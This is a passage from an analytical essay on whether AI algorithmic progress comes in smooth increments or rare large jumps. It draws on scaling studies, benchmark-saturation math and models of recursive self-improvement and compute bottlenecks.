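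Next, they trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute to reach. Most of the smaller changes had no such tendency. They also calculated the benefit of a change in how developers divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more data. An influential rule from 2020 recommended too little data, and the error cost more as models grew. Extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2023, the gains are:

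| Change | Gain | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| More data for each size of model | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the total. This figure relies on a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of the size of leading models. The two changes still account for more than half of the total if the estimated difference in how the designs scale is 25% too high or too low. The study may also have missed many small improvements. Ho, Besiroglu and others had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Even if small improvements made up the whole difference between the two estimates, the two large changes would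 still account for about 72%.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is less even than smooth trends make it appear, with rare changes of design between long periods of refinement. But one large invention can still produce years of smooth progress if its benefit grows as compute steadily increases. They estimate that a Transformer-based design trained with ever more compute gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, with no new ideas, but gains nothing relative to an ordinary Transformer.

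Gains that grow with scale are also hard to spot in small experiments. The 63% figure implies that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the new design's advantage by about 2.2. If the new and old designs perform equally well at some compute budget, the new one needs about five times as much compute as the old one at a hundredth of that budget, and an eleventh as much at a thousand times that budget. A laboratory that tests only at the smallest scale will reject the new design. Extra firms with small budgets therefore add few chances of recognising such an idea.

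Progress has been more incremental in small experiments such as the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. By early 2025, contestants had cut the training time fifteenfold with 21 separate innovations in almost every part of the process, including the code. If the innovations had contributed equally, each would have made training about 14% faster. These small advances came from many people, much as Christiano's argument implies. But the contest keeps the target fixed and the model small, so it can't reveal ideas that help only at a much larger scale. It also measures time, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured computation. Both findings could be right if AI has many small gains available at every scale and a few large ones that emerge as compute grows.

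### Testing lumpiness with citations

The economist Robin Hanson, who expects AI progress to come mostly in small steps, proposed a simpler test in 2018. He reasoned that if advances in machine learning are unusually uneven in size, citations of machine-learning papers should be unusually uneven too. In most disciplines, the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson predicted that machine learning would fit this pattern. He also argued that one impressive result, such as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, should barely change estimates of how large advances usually are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

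A highly unequal distribution of citations in machine learning would count against Hanson, but a distribution similar to that in other fields would be hard to interpret. Researchers are more likely to cite papers that already have many citations, which could produce a similar distribution in every field, whatever the sizes of the advances. Hanson concedes that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it improved efficiency by 10% or a hundredfold. The test also can't distinguish a large gain that arrives at once from one that grows with compute over six years.

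### The record of 2025 and 2026

Direct measures of recent progress give conflicting results about how even it has been. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that the company's AI research and development had not accelerated significantly from end to end, and that humans remained involved even as AI automated some components. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

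Progress in a single skill can be less regular. Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. By AI Impacts' measure, this jump was real but small, far below ten years of progress. Mantell and Stewart report a faster change in the strategy video game Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

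Scores rose most abruptly on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

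### How steady progress can look abrupt

Ho and colleagues offer a way to compare such results. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests and fitted a single scale to both the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties. In their model:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the test, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. The slope α is high when a test's tasks are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

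Suppose capability rises at a steady pace and a test's score goes from 1% in March to 70% in November. The formula gives 4% in May, 13% in July and 37% in September, then 90% the following January. The score barely moves at first, then rises by more than 30 points between September and November because of how the test is designed, and slows again near the top.

If capability grew by 0.55 units a year, the average rate of frontier progress that Ho and colleagues found, ARC-AGI-3 would need a slope of about 15 to produce this rise. If the slope were half that, capability would have had to grow twice as fast. The scores alone are therefore not enough to determine whether progress sped up, or whether developers improved general reasoning or worked on the kind of problem in the test.

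Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the frontier on the combined scale and found that its slope nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The change came a few months before the first reasoning models, so it may have had other causes too. It may also be a product of the method, which wrongly detected accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Even if the change is real, it is an acceleration without a large jump in capability.

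*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) attributes such disagreements to whether a measure has an upper limit. The table covers a task with many steps, in which any single error ruins the result. It assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the error rate falls tenfold in each period.

| Error rate per step | Success on a 100-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
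|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

The underlying improvement is the same in every period. Success on the 100-step task goes from almost nothing to 90% in two periods and then has little room to rise, but the length of task a model can handle keeps growing tenfold each period. A company that needs 90% reliability on the 100-step task would have no use for the first two models but could use the third, which is the kind of gap between technology and impact that Yudkowsky describes.

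The choice of measure also affects the apparent gap between developers. A firm that is always one period behind trails by more than 50 points at one stage and fewer than 10 at the next, so it seems to catch up even though it remains a factor of ten behind in task length. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, a developer with a fixed budget eventually comes close to one whose spending grows exponentially, if better hardware and algorithms keep benefiting both.

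### When AI does the research

AI systems could add research effort without adding organisations or even many new ideas. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of one model, but the copies have the same training and may often try the same approaches.

Suppose a model's preferred approach to a problem has a 50% chance of being viable, and each copy has a 1% chance of making it work if it is. At least one of a hundred copies succeeds 32% of the time, and at least one of a thousand succeeds 50% of the time. As with the Alzheimer's projects that shared one hypothesis, adding more copies can't raise the chance above 50%. Now divide the thousand copies equally among five models that prefer different approaches, each with an independent 50% chance of being viable. The chance that at least one copy succeeds rises to 94%. A single model could match this if researchers could get its copies to pursue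 five equally good approaches, so the advantage of using several models depends on how varied one model's ideas are when researchers ask for variety.

Extra copies of a model still speed up research, since a thousand will probably find a solution sooner than a hundred if the model's usual approach works. Progress is likely to be quick on problems that suit the model and to stall across all the copies on the rest, until a new model with different strengths arrives. Since a developer can replace all its copies at once, progress on the stalled problems may resume at the same time. Having several developers could then matter more than it does now, because their models would be trained differently. This advantage would shrink if the models were trained on similar data and tended to produce the same ideas.

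AI systems that do research could also improve their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and grows if it produces 1.001. A tiny difference in design determines which happens. How quickly the two cases diverge depends on how long each generation takes. After a thousand generations, the number of neutrons is 37% of its original level in the first case and 2.7 times that level in the second. A thousand generations take minutes or less in a reactor, but would take 83 years if a new AI model came out every month.

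Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar threshold. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model of given capability. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if a 1% rise in A increases the amount of improvement per year by more than 1%. The total effect is the sum of two parts:

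direct effect of A on research + (effect of A on AI capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

The direct effect includes the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the loop through AI capability adds 0.3, the growth rate of efficiency falls by 13% each time efficiency doubles. If the loop adds 0.7 instead, the growth rate rises by 15% with each doubling.

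In the second case, progress would look smooth for a long time. If the first doubling took six months, the next would take a little over five, and after three years a doubling would take about six weeks. If nothing else changed, efficiency would become infinite after just under four years. No single step would be a jump, and the calculation does not include the number of firms.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI capabilities to AI research is still too weak for acceleration to sustain itself. That would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%, and they say it has been rising. Google's finding of no significant acceleration is consistent with a figure below the threshold. Both the model and the data are very uncertain, so the estimate doesn't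 rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Why better algorithms may wait for compute

The feedback could also weaken if research needs something that AI models can't supply. Suppose researchers spend 80% of a project's time thinking and programming and 20% waiting for experiments to run on a fixed stock of chips. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the whole project becomes 3.6 times as fast. Even if that work took no time at all, the project would be only five times as fast. To speed it up further, the laboratory would need more compute or experiments that use less of it.

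Cunningham and colleagues list human judgement and good data as other possible bottlenecks. They distinguish narrow improvement, in which AI gets better at optimising tests of AI research, from broad improvement in economically useful work. Narrow improvement could therefore accelerate rapidly while broad improvement is much smoother.

If an idea's benefit grows with scale, as the Transformer's did, AI researchers would need large experiments to recognise it and large training runs to get the full benefit. Even with many good ideas, they would have to wait for the computing capacity to test them. Progress might then follow the growth of computing capacity. It would be smooth if chips arrived steadily, but could stall for every developer at once if power, capital or chips ran short. Yudkowsky's faster scenario requires an AI that can keep improving itself with the hardware it already has,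 or can quickly get more.

A shortage of compute also creates a trade-off between the number of developers and the size of their experiments. A hundred developers with 1% of the world's compute each could pursue a hundred approaches, but none could test an idea with more than that 1%. All hundred might reject the new design in the earlier example, which matches the old one only at a certain compute budget, while a single developer with all the compute would see that it was about to overtake the old one.
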